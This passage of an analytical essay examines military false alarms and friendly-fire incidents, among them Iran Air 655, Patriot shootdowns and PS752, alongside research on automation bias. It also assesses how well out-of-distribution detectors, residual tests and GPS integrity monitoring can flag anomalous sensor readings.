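where S is the strength of the incoming noise, A is the antenna's effective area and k is Boltzmann's constant. Knipp and colleagues cite a peak of 373,000 solar flux units at 606 MHz, which is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square metre per hertz. Suppose the burst was equally strong at the radars' 440 MHz and that half of a Thule reflector's 6,100 square metres was effective. With the beam on the Sun, the noise temperature would have been about 4 billion kelvin. A beam pointing elsewhere might have picked up a ten-thousandth of that, which is still roughly a thousand times the noise of an ordinary receiver.

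It's unclear how long the forecasters took to persuade anyone. EARTH Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* says commanders were confident of a solar cause within an hour of the radar blackouts, while National Geographic says the team identified the cause in about ten minutes. Both could be true if the forecasters spent most of the hour convincing other people. Much of the evidence is recollection. Some of Knipp's co-authors were present or took part in the later analysis, and part of the story comes from memorial tributes to the forecasters' commander, who died in 2015. However, Air Force documents from the early 1980s support the claim that the forecasters notified NORAD in real time. The documents also say that outside agencies, unaware of the solar activity, made "uninformed decisions".

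SAC had meanwhile put extra bombers on ready-to-launch status. They stayed on the ground, and Knipp told CBS News she doesn't know how close they came to taking off. Calling them back after takeoff would have been difficult because the same storm was disrupting the radio links.

In the Second World War, some radar operators mistook solar noise for enemy jamming. In 1967, the command post could reach someone who understood the Sun. A different error occurred after another flare in July 2002, when a NORAD radar site reported "multiple inbounds" that Knipp and colleagues attribute to solar interference.

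### Why the famous cases flatter people

People reached the right answer in all seven incidents in the table, although in June 1980 bomber crews had started their engines by then. Seven correct answers are limited evidence of human reliability, because people who got such cases wrong 35 percent of the time would still get seven in a row right about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

The seven aren't a random sample either, because if leaders had launched missiles in response to one of these warnings, nobody might have survived to record it. Who happened to be on duty also mattered. Chatham House notes that Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night, and that Bruce Blair, who knew Petrov, thought Petrov's training hadn't conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final.

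Air defence crews also have minutes to interpret an ambiguous reading, but their mistakes leave wreckage and lead to official inquiries. This sample has the opposite bias, towards mistakes, because few people investigate a crew that correctly holds its fire. We can't use either kind of case to estimate how often people miss cues, but the inquiries describe how it happens.

Soviet air defences missed a cue weeks before Petrov's alarm. They had been tracking an American spy plane near Kamchatka, lost it and picked up the Korean airliner instead. The fighter pilot sent to intercept it reported flashing lights, which would have been odd on a spy plane, and then received the order to fire. Chatham House says the lights had raised no concern on the ground.

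### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the episode from recordings made by the ship's Aegis combat system. The system had correct data, which showed the airliner at 12,950 feet, flying at 385 knots and climbing, when the first missile left the ship. Several crew members instead remembered it at 7,000 to 8,000 feet, and one remembered it descending at 445 knots.

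The investigators couldn't reconcile these reports with the recordings. Cox (2018) offers an explanation in *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for it. The computer gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

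The recordings partly support this. An operator briefly selected the new 4474, which was flying at 448 knots, very close to the reported speed, but at 11,900 feet. The airliner had climbed past 7,800 feet a few minutes before the missiles hit it, and fell back through that height only afterwards. Some of the crew may have seen that figure as the airliner fell and remembered seeing it earlier.

Other people did notice that the aircraft might be civilian. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate USS Sides, two men judged that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims and said they had told a senior officer, who didn't remember hearing them. The frigate's captain also decided that the aircraft was no threat but, according to Cox, didn't pass this on because he assumed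 the Vincennes's crew had better information than he did.

The captain of the Vincennes also gave weight to the airliner's failure to answer ten radio warnings. But the ship had sent seven of them on a military distress frequency, three on the international distress frequency, and none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using, so an airliner was also likely not to answer.

The investigators concluded that if the captain had relied only on his combat system, he "might not have engaged". Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude alone would have changed the captain's mind, and argued that no sensor had clearly ruled out an F-14. That is true of each cue on its own, but the cues are stronger evidence together. The aircraft was climbing, flying inside a commercial air corridor, sending a civilian transponder code and giving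 off no detectable fighter radar signals. If each of those four facts favoured an airliner by only three to one, and they were independent, together they would favour it by 81 to one.

### When silence looks hostile

Military aircraft answer a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). If enemies never answer and friends fail to answer with probability f, silence is 1/f times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. That ratio is 100 when f is 1 percent, but only 2 when the equipment fails half the time. A crew that doesn't know about the failures will be far too confident that a silent aircraft is an enemy, a problem similar to that of the dead data link in November 1979.

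During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked a third fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The batteries appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles as well, which would make friendly aircraft two of the 11 targets, or 18 percent. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure for friendly fire's share of engagements.

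The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of its Tornado found that the battery's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radar missile coming straight at the crew. The crew queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no answer and fired. The aircraft's IFF had probably failed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries had too much autonomy, identified aircraft poorly and couldn't combine their radar data with data from other sensors, according to SpaceNews. The task force wanted operators to play a larger part in choosing targets, but they may not have had the skills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained Patriot officers for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of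 the skills they needed for tracking aircraft had "atrophied". The identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the task force, which is quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

The same mistake recurred in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the Navy inquiry's findings. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that both IFF and Link 16, a network that connects ships and aircraft, were working. But both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew tagged the two jets as "unknown".

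The clearest cue was a radio call, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also attributes the incident partly to a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up and insisting. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" in 1988 did speak up, but the ship still fired.

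Two cases from 2026 are harder to learn from because the statements about them don't explain what the people who fired had seen. On 2 March, CENTCOM, the American command for the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three fighters during an Iranian attack. On 4 December, an American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz through "incorrect targeting", according to a preliminary assessment reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). Both incidents happened amid real drone and missile attacks, when crews had good reason to expect more.

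### A radar pointing the wrong way

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's air defence crews were expecting American retaliation for Iranian missile strikes on US troops in Iraq. One of their missile units shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 (PS752) soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The missile crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar. AFP's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet* reports that Iran put the error at 107 degrees.

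*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by a Canadian government team, used a figure of 105 degrees for the error in the direction shown on the operator's display. The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast, but on the display it would have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

The operator could have caught the error by comparing one airliner's position on his display with its known position, because a misaligned radar shifts every aircraft by the same angle. The team thinks this radar had probably been running for six hours. It concludes that the error should have been obvious to the unit's commanders, who had very probably discussed earlier departures with the operator. Iran hasn't shown whether anyone passed civilian flight data to the unit, according to the report's chapter *Command and Control Failures*.

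Iran's investigators put more of the blame on the operator. DW reports that they thought he could have recognised an airliner despite the false direction, and that he fired without a reply from the coordination centre. Both criticisms may be fair, but the Canadian one is more useful because the operator had only seconds to judge a single target, while he and his commanders had hours to notice that everything appeared in the wrong place.

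### Measuring automation bias

Experiments can show how often people miss cues, because the experimenters decide when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems the machine hasn't flagged.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it. SAC's officers in 1980 did better in a similar position, with a false display and true sensor data side by side.

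Experience helps people catch wrong suggestions, but even experienced people miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

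Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with such training, received advice from a language model. Those whose advice had errors planted in half the cases scored 73 percent on diagnosis, against 85 percent for those given unaltered advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) is the study closest to air defence. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or a machine. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much.

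None of these volunteers thought missiles were coming at them, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a warning centre. But they are a reason not to assume that a person placed between a machine and a weapon will catch the machine's errors. Nor is the machine always the one in error. On the Vincennes, the crew got the altitude wrong even though the computer had it right.

### The flash that experts explained away

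Doubting a signal can also be a mistake. On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces exactly this pattern, which the Vela satellites were built to detect. The fireball flashes, its shock front briefly hides the hot interior, and when the front clears, a second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first.

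The White House appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT, which reported in 1980 that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Its main reason was a mismatch between the satellite's two light sensors. One was more sensitive than the other, but a distant flash of a given brightness should always produce the same pair of readings. The first flash fit this pattern but the second didn't, which suggested a source close to the satellite, where each sensor would have a different view of it. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

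Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), dispute this. The two sensors' readings also drifted apart during confirmed explosions, usually from about a tenth of a second after the start. The panel compared the flash with 12 earlier explosions, but the data for those stopped where the drift began, so the comparison left out the behaviour that made the 1979 signal look strange. The drift did start unusually early in 1979. Wright and De Geer attribute this to the satellite's age and point to similar behaviour in later tests of its equipment. They also argue that most debris from an impact would have flown away from the sensors' field of view.

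Two other working Vela satellites and two infrared warning satellites with similar light sensors did not record the flash. But an explosion could have been outside their view or under thick cloud, so this was weak evidence against one, like the lack of Soviet radar detections in Petrov's first five minutes.

Wright and De Geer do more to weaken the panel's objection than to prove there was an explosion, although they say that radioactive traces and underwater sound also support one. The panel had no model of how a meteoroid could produce such a signal. But Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals over the years, and the panel decided that this was another.

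## Can a detector that sees only the sensor signal flag such inputs?

The scientists who judged the 1979 Vela flash compared it with 12 earlier explosions and decided it didn't fit. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector automates this kind of comparison. It gives each new reading an OOD score and flags the reading if the score passes a threshold. The detectors in this section use only the reading itself, without a second sensor, news reports or a record of where the data came from.

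### From a reading to a score

Many detectors make use of a classifier that engineers have already trained for another job. A neural-network classifier works in stages. It turns the input into a list of numbers, z, called features. From these it computes one number for each label, f₁, f₂ and so on, called logits. It then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, using the softmax function:

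p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

A score can use any of these stages. The classic baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, uses the last one. It treats an input as suspicious when the highest of its probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, is low:

S_softmax = 1 − max p_i

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logits instead:

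S_energy = −log Σ_i e^(f_i)

An energy score computed from a classifier's logits keeps information that softmax discards. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For one pair of images, the softmax confidence was 1.00 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the unfamiliar one, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Two other common scores use the features. The Mahalanobis score, described in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of features and measures the distance to the nearest cloud's centre, μ_c:

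S_Mahalanobis = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within a class. A deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar examples hardly vary. The nearest-neighbour score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) assumes nothing about the shape of the clouds. It scales every list of features to length one and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example, z_(k):

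S_neighbour = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Other detectors don't need a classifier. A density model estimates p(x), how probable a reading x is among familiar data, and flags improbable readings. A reconstruction model learns to compress familiar readings and rebuild them. Designers hope it will rebuild unfamiliar readings badly, so they use the rebuilding error, ‖x − x̂‖², as its score, where x̂ is the rebuilt reading.

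Engineers usually choose the threshold from familiar data alone, for example so that 95 percent of familiar inputs score below it, and some statistical methods can guarantee such a rate. Setting the threshold this way doesn't determine how many unfamiliar inputs also score below it and pass. Researchers report that pass rate and the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1.0 for a perfect one.

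These two measures can give different impressions of the same detector. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with an energy score for a classifier of small photographs, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 51 to 33 percent, but the AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

### A dog that looks like an ordinary truck

The truck depot's camera can show how an unfamiliar input gets a confident label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its classifier has learned a single feature, z. It averages 3 for trucks and −3 for cars, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The logits are 3z for "truck" and −3z for "car".

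| Picture | z | Confidence in "truck" | Energy | Mahalanobis score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical truck | 3 | over 99.999% | −9.0 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 99.999% | −6.0 | 1 |
| Pile of crates | 9 | practically 100% | −27.0 | 36 |
| Small van | 0 | 50% | −0.7 | 9 |

Thresholds that accept 95 percent of trucks and cars would be about 99.97 percent for confidence, −4.1 for energy and 3.8 for the Mahalanobis score. The dog passes all three because the classifier has learned only one feature, and on that feature the dog differs only slightly from a typical truck. The crates look like nothing the classifier has seen, but they get higher confidence and lower energy than a real truck, so only the Mahalanobis score flags them. All three scores flag the van, even though it comes to the depot every week.

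A real network has hundreds or thousands of features, but that doesn't help if none describes what distinguishes a dog from a truck or a car. Fur is useless for telling trucks from cars, so training the network on that task doesn't favor a feature for it.

A detector can sometimes flag an unfamiliar input even when the classifier is confident about it. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91 percent. Confidence still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits.

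### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that the dog's case is typical of a basic mistake. The softmax and energy scores measure how unclear the label is, and the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how unusual the learned features are. None of these scores measures whether the input came from a different source.

In one experiment, a network was trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks until it was about 95 percent accurate, and was then shown dogs. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

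Uncertainty scores can flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, contain several objects, so a network's uncertainty about the label is justified even though the photographs are familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. A network was also as confident about pictures of striped textures as it was about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, an average of 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images passed the softmax test when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

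Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the error a better score could remove. They trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. A real detector would never have those labels for the unfamiliar images. They argue that if even the oracle can't separate new examples of the two groups, no method that uses the same features can. On the hardest image set, the oracle's error stayed above 5 percent for the largest network they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale image data.

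A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the remaining images, so their description of this error as irreducible is too strong.

The gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors is better evidence for their case. Much of that gap came from irrelevant features. When the researchers limited the Mahalanobis score to the most helpful combinations of features, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped most with one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at catching others, so an engineer would have to know which kind to expect before choosing the combinations.

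Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an added "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10 percent, which is a serious drawback for a sensor that has to keep working in bad weather.

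### Where the scores work better

The dog experiment is a hard test, because cats and dogs look alike and the network had seen only three classes. Detectors do much better when unfamiliar inputs differ greatly from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 0.95 when they mixed photographs of whole scenes with the small pictures of objects that their classifier knew. After Liu and colleagues retrained their network with a large set of unrelated images, only 3.3 percent of unfamiliar images passed, but Li and colleagues found this kind of training resource-intensive.

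Researchers who favour the Mahalanobis score argue that many of its failures can be repaired. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein count it among the most effective scores on ImageNet but find that its performance varies greatly between networks. They attribute this to differences in the features' length, which break the assumption of bell-shaped clouds, and show that scaling the features to the same length helps. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a measure of how much an input's distances to the classes vary. A familiar input should be close to one class and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar one may be about equally far from all of them. This should help detect a strange object whose features fall between the clouds, but it would do little to detect a dog whose features fall in the middle of the truck cloud.

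The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. *Open Horizons* (2025) compares all four scores on the same networks. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 for Mahalanobis to 0.65 for energy. With CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, all four were between 0.84 and 0.88. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that broad training helps, since a network trained on a wide range of images is more likely to have a feature for fur.

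A warning sensor is at a disadvantage here because it produces one narrow kind of data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that a classifier's features lose variety especially severely when it is trained on a single domain. According to *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), most practical work on out-of-distribution detection is done in single-domain settings, such as satellite imagery, but little theory has been published about them.

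Some bad results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The documents meant to be unfamiliar were memos, but the detector's training examples of familiar documents also included memos. Removing the memos from the training examples and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911.

Balachandran describes this work as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and part of it supports that argument. In 19 settings without the fault, a classifier given the correct answers separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors without those answers couldn't match it. The network contained the information, but these detectors had no way to identify which part of it to use.

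### Limits that a better network won't remove

No detector can learn from familiar data alone to catch every kind of unfamiliar input. Any useful detector must accept some range of readings, or it would flag everything. A new source might produce readings only within that range, and the detector would miss all of them. The familiar data can't rule out such a source because they contain no information about it. Guaranteed detection therefore requires an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, for example that they never resemble familiar ones.

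When the two do overlap, some errors are unavoidable. Let p(x) be the distribution of familiar readings and q(x) the distribution of unfamiliar ones. For any score and any threshold,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

where a false alarm is a flag on a familiar reading and a miss is an unfamiliar reading that passes. The right-hand side is the overlap between the distributions. It is 0 if they never overlap and 1 if they are identical, in which case the detector does no better than a coin.

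Density models might seem to avoid the problems of classifiers, since they estimate directly how common a reading is. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that a reading x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a density model supplies only the bottom half of this fraction. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar readings that average 0 and unfamiliar ones that average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that knows the familiar density perfectly reaches an AUROC of about 0.86, while one that simply flags high readings reaches 0.92. The density model wastes suspicion on very low readings, which the new source almost never produces.

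A high probability density doesn't prove that a reading is familiar. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 independent measurements at once, each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reading with the highest density is 1,000 zeros, but almost all genuine readings lie at a distance of about √1,000, or 32, from it. A broken sensor stuck at its average value would therefore get the best possible density score.

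A detector can instead check whether a reading is typical, for example by measuring its distance from zero, which would expose the stuck sensor. But Li and colleagues point out that the same reading would look normal if the detector checked the average of the 1,000 measurements, so someone still has to decide which property matters.

Measuring a signal on a different scale can reverse which of two inputs looks more familiar under a density model. Suppose the strength of a radar echo, x, has the density e^(−x). An echo of strength 0.1 has a density of 0.90, so it looks more familiar than an echo of strength 1, which has a density of 0.37. Engineers often work with the logarithm of the strength, whose density is xe^(−x). The weaker echo's density is then 0.09 and the stronger one's is still 0.37, so the weaker echo looks less familiar, although neither echo has changed.

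These problems occur in practice. Li and colleagues cite earlier work, including a paper by Nalisnick and others, in which density models assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They also added noise to pictures of textures and tested whether a modern image generator trained on ImageNet could reconstruct them. It often did so accurately, even though it had not been trained on such pictures, so reconstruction error isn't a dependable way to detect novelty.

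### Tests on radar and infrared data

Most of these results come from ordinary photographs. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested the nearest-neighbour score on synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a picture of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. The researchers, who include staff of US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks to recognise ten types of military vehicle in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. They set the threshold to flag 1 percent of familiar images. The results for four of the networks were:

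| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Vehicle correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New simulations with the same noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulations without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images from a much higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | – |
| Pure noise | 100% | – |

The score easily caught inputs unrelated to radar images of vehicles. It was a poor guide to whether the networks would identify a vehicle correctly, because it flagged the clean simulations far more often than the real images even though the networks identified the clean ones better. The flags still had some value, since among the real images from similar angles, the least accurate of the four networks correctly identified about 76 percent of those that passed and 52 percent of those flagged. None of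 the tests included an unknown type of vehicle.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognize 30 types of civilian vehicle from viewing angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and another ten types from 15 degrees only. When tested on the ten types at 60 degrees, the networks assigned 89.5 percent of the images to one of the 30 types they had seen at that angle. They identified only 9 percent correctly, compared with 22 percent when the training data had no 60-degree images of any type. The networks seem to have associated the 60-degree view itself with the 30 types. Shaya calls these errors confident but reports only the predicted labels, so an uncertainty score might have caught some of them.

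Shaya also removed the vehicles from an older collection of radar images by blanking out the centre of each image. A network trained and tested on these images still identified the missing vehicle 73 percent of the time from the ground around it. A feature-based score could also rely on the ground, so it might flag a familiar vehicle in a new field or miss a new vehicle in a familiar field.

Shaya suggests a safeguard that checks the radar's viewing angle instead of the image. The system would compare the angle from which the radar took the image with the angles in its library and send the image to an analyst if the gap was large.

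Detectors do better on radar range profiles, which record how echo strength varies with distance along a target. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.905 for detecting unknown targets under several kinds of jamming at once, while accepting 99.75 percent of known targets. This is encouraging for missile warning, where jamming is likely, but the measured data covered only three classes of target.

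In some radar research, the operator wants to find the unfamiliar input. *GEPC* (2026) treats patches of empty sea as familiar and any patch containing a ship as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) uses a reconstruction model to find targets among unwanted echoes and noise. This makes sense when ships or aircraft are the only unfamiliar things likely to appear. A missile warning system that worked this way would raise its score for an attack, the Moon or a broken cable, so the score alone could not distinguish between them.

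Infrared tests mostly measure whether a network can still find its targets. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one infrared detector's detection score fell from 65.5 to 31.2 when the researchers added random noise to the images, and to 9.8 with simulated snow. *FSGNet* (2026) shows that newer networks raised fewer false alarms than older methods in most scenes, although one newer network still raised many when the targets were faint. These results give reason to expect errors in unusual light, but they don't show whether an OOD score would rise when sunlight glints off a cloud.

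### What a score could have caught

A flag could have given the duty officers a reason to distrust the automatic label, but it could not have ruled out an attack, because a real mass attack would also have looked unfamiliar.

The strength of the Moon's echo in 1960 might not have stood out. On the same rough figures as before, the Moon at an apparent range of 1,330 km would have returned as much power as an object of about 14 square metres at that distance, which isn't absurd for a rocket. The echo's slow movement and spread over several ranges were much stranger. A detector that scored single echoes could easily have passed it, but one that scored the whole track would probably have flagged it within minutes.

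**Sunlight, 1983.** A classifier trained to separate missile flames from fires would not have needed to learn what separates flames from glints, just as Li and colleagues' network did not need to learn what separates cats from dogs. If its features also described the whole scene, the score might have risen as the satellite's view crossed from day to night, much as Rainey and colleagues' score rose when the viewing angle changed. But the score might then also have risen at other crossings between day and night, and for a real launch in the same light. Testing this would require the satellite's own recordings.

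In the 1995 research rocket incident, the Russian computer matched the rocket to the closest entry in its library and, like Shaya's networks, labelled it as a known type. A distance score could have shown how close the match was. The match might have been very close at first, but the last stage's short burn should have made it much worse, provided that burn time was one of the features. The warning would then have changed from "Trident" to "unknown rocket", which is more accurate but not necessarily more reassuring.

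In June 1980, a faulty chip put 2s into messages that normally contained only zeros. Any detector would have flagged the 2s, but it would also have flagged the first message of a real attack. A score based on how simulated attacks develop could have done better, because the counts changed erratically, as they would not have in any exercise.

If a test scenario, such as the simulated raid of November 1979, imitates a real attack perfectly, simulated and real inputs have the same distribution, and any score based on their content has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for telling them apart. A larger network or a better formula can't change this.

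Such cases are hard to catch even when the content isn't identical. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) compared simulated road scenes with stored examples of normal driving. Their simplest detector caught 57 percent of the scenes with objects that didn't belong on a road, but only 4 percent of those where a stop sign was part of a billboard, because the sign was familiar and only its setting was wrong.

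The 1979 scenario may have contained traces that a score could have detected, such as numbers that were too tidy or missiles that were too evenly spaced. But such traces are also flaws in the exercise, and the better the writers become at removing them, the fewer remain for a detector to find.

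## Can a machine check a signal against physics and other sensors?

A score computed from one reading can't distinguish a perfect simulation from a real attack. A machine can do better if it also has a model of how the object should move, a second sensor watching the same place, or a way to determine where the data came from.

### Predicting the next measurement

A residual test predicts the next measurement, subtracts the prediction from the sensor's reading, and checks whether the difference is larger than ordinary errors would produce. Engineers could already make such predictions before the Moon alarm. Stone and Banner record that in 1958 Lincoln Laboratory installed a computer at its Millstone radar to calculate missile trajectories and impact points from the echoes.

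Suppose a radar detects something at a range of 1,330 km, and a tracking program assumes it is a missile approaching at 3 km per second. Ten seconds later the range should be 1,300 km. If the object is really the Moon, its apparent range will hardly have changed, and the residual, the gap between the measured and predicted ranges, will be about 30 km. If the combined error in prediction and measurement has a standard deviation of 5 km, dividing the residual by 5 km and squaring gives (30/5)² = 36. If the missile assumption were right and the errors were normally distributed, the result would be below 3.84 in 95 percent of cases, and chance alone would produce a value of 36 or more about twice in a billion tries.

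For several measurements at once, the formula is

d² = rᵀS⁻¹r

where r is the list of residuals and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors usually are and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis score uses the same formula but measures the distance from typical training examples. A residual test measures it from what should be happening at that moment.

The matrix matters because two readings can each look normal but be unusual as a pair. For example, suppose two thermometers in the same pipe have errors with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually err in the same direction. If one reads 1.5 standard deviations above its prediction and the other 1.5 below, each scores 2.25 alone and passes. Together they score 45, far above the 95 percent limit of 5.99 for two measurements. If both had read 1.5 above, the pair would have scored only 2.4.

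A 95 percent limit flags one good measurement in 20. A check that runs every 30 seconds would raise 144 false alarms a day, so engineers usually choose a higher limit or wait for several failures in a row.

A large residual also rules out only the assumption behind the prediction. A missile flying across the radar's line of sight changes its range slowly too, so the program would have to test many other paths before ruling out a missile. It would need data on every type of missile, and a real attack with an unfamiliar type could fail every test. The check can also miss slow errors, because most tracking programs use each accepted measurement to update the next prediction, and a reading that drifts slowly enough can pull the prediction along with it.

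### How navigation receivers check their satellites

An aircraft's GPS receiver can run a residual test without a model of the aircraft's motion by checking satellites against each other. The receiver estimates its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. It needs four satellites to work out its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses any additional satellites as a check.

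With five satellites, a GPS receiver can detect when the measured distances don't fit a single position. It can't tell which distance is wrong, because any four will fit some position. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn, and if one is faulty, only the set without it should be consistent. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) notes that success also depends on where the satellites are in the sky.

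The required error rates come from a short calculation in Lee and Van Dyke's *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159*, written for an American aviation standards body. The receiver may give dangerously misleading information at most once in ten million hours. An unannounced satellite fault occurs about once in 10,000 hours among the satellites a typical user can see. RAIM must therefore miss no more than one fault in 1,000:

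10⁻⁴ faults per hour × 10⁻³ missed = 10⁻⁷ per hour

A position error is considered dangerous above 2 nautical miles en route, 1 near the airport and 0.3 on the simpler kind of landing approach. The receiver uses the satellites' positions to calculate a protection level, the position error above which it is guaranteed to detect 99.9 percent of faults. If the protection level is larger than the limit for that stage of the flight, RAIM is unavailable. The receiver can therefore signal when its check is too weak to rely on, a warning that an officer looking at an empty radar screen often doesn't have.

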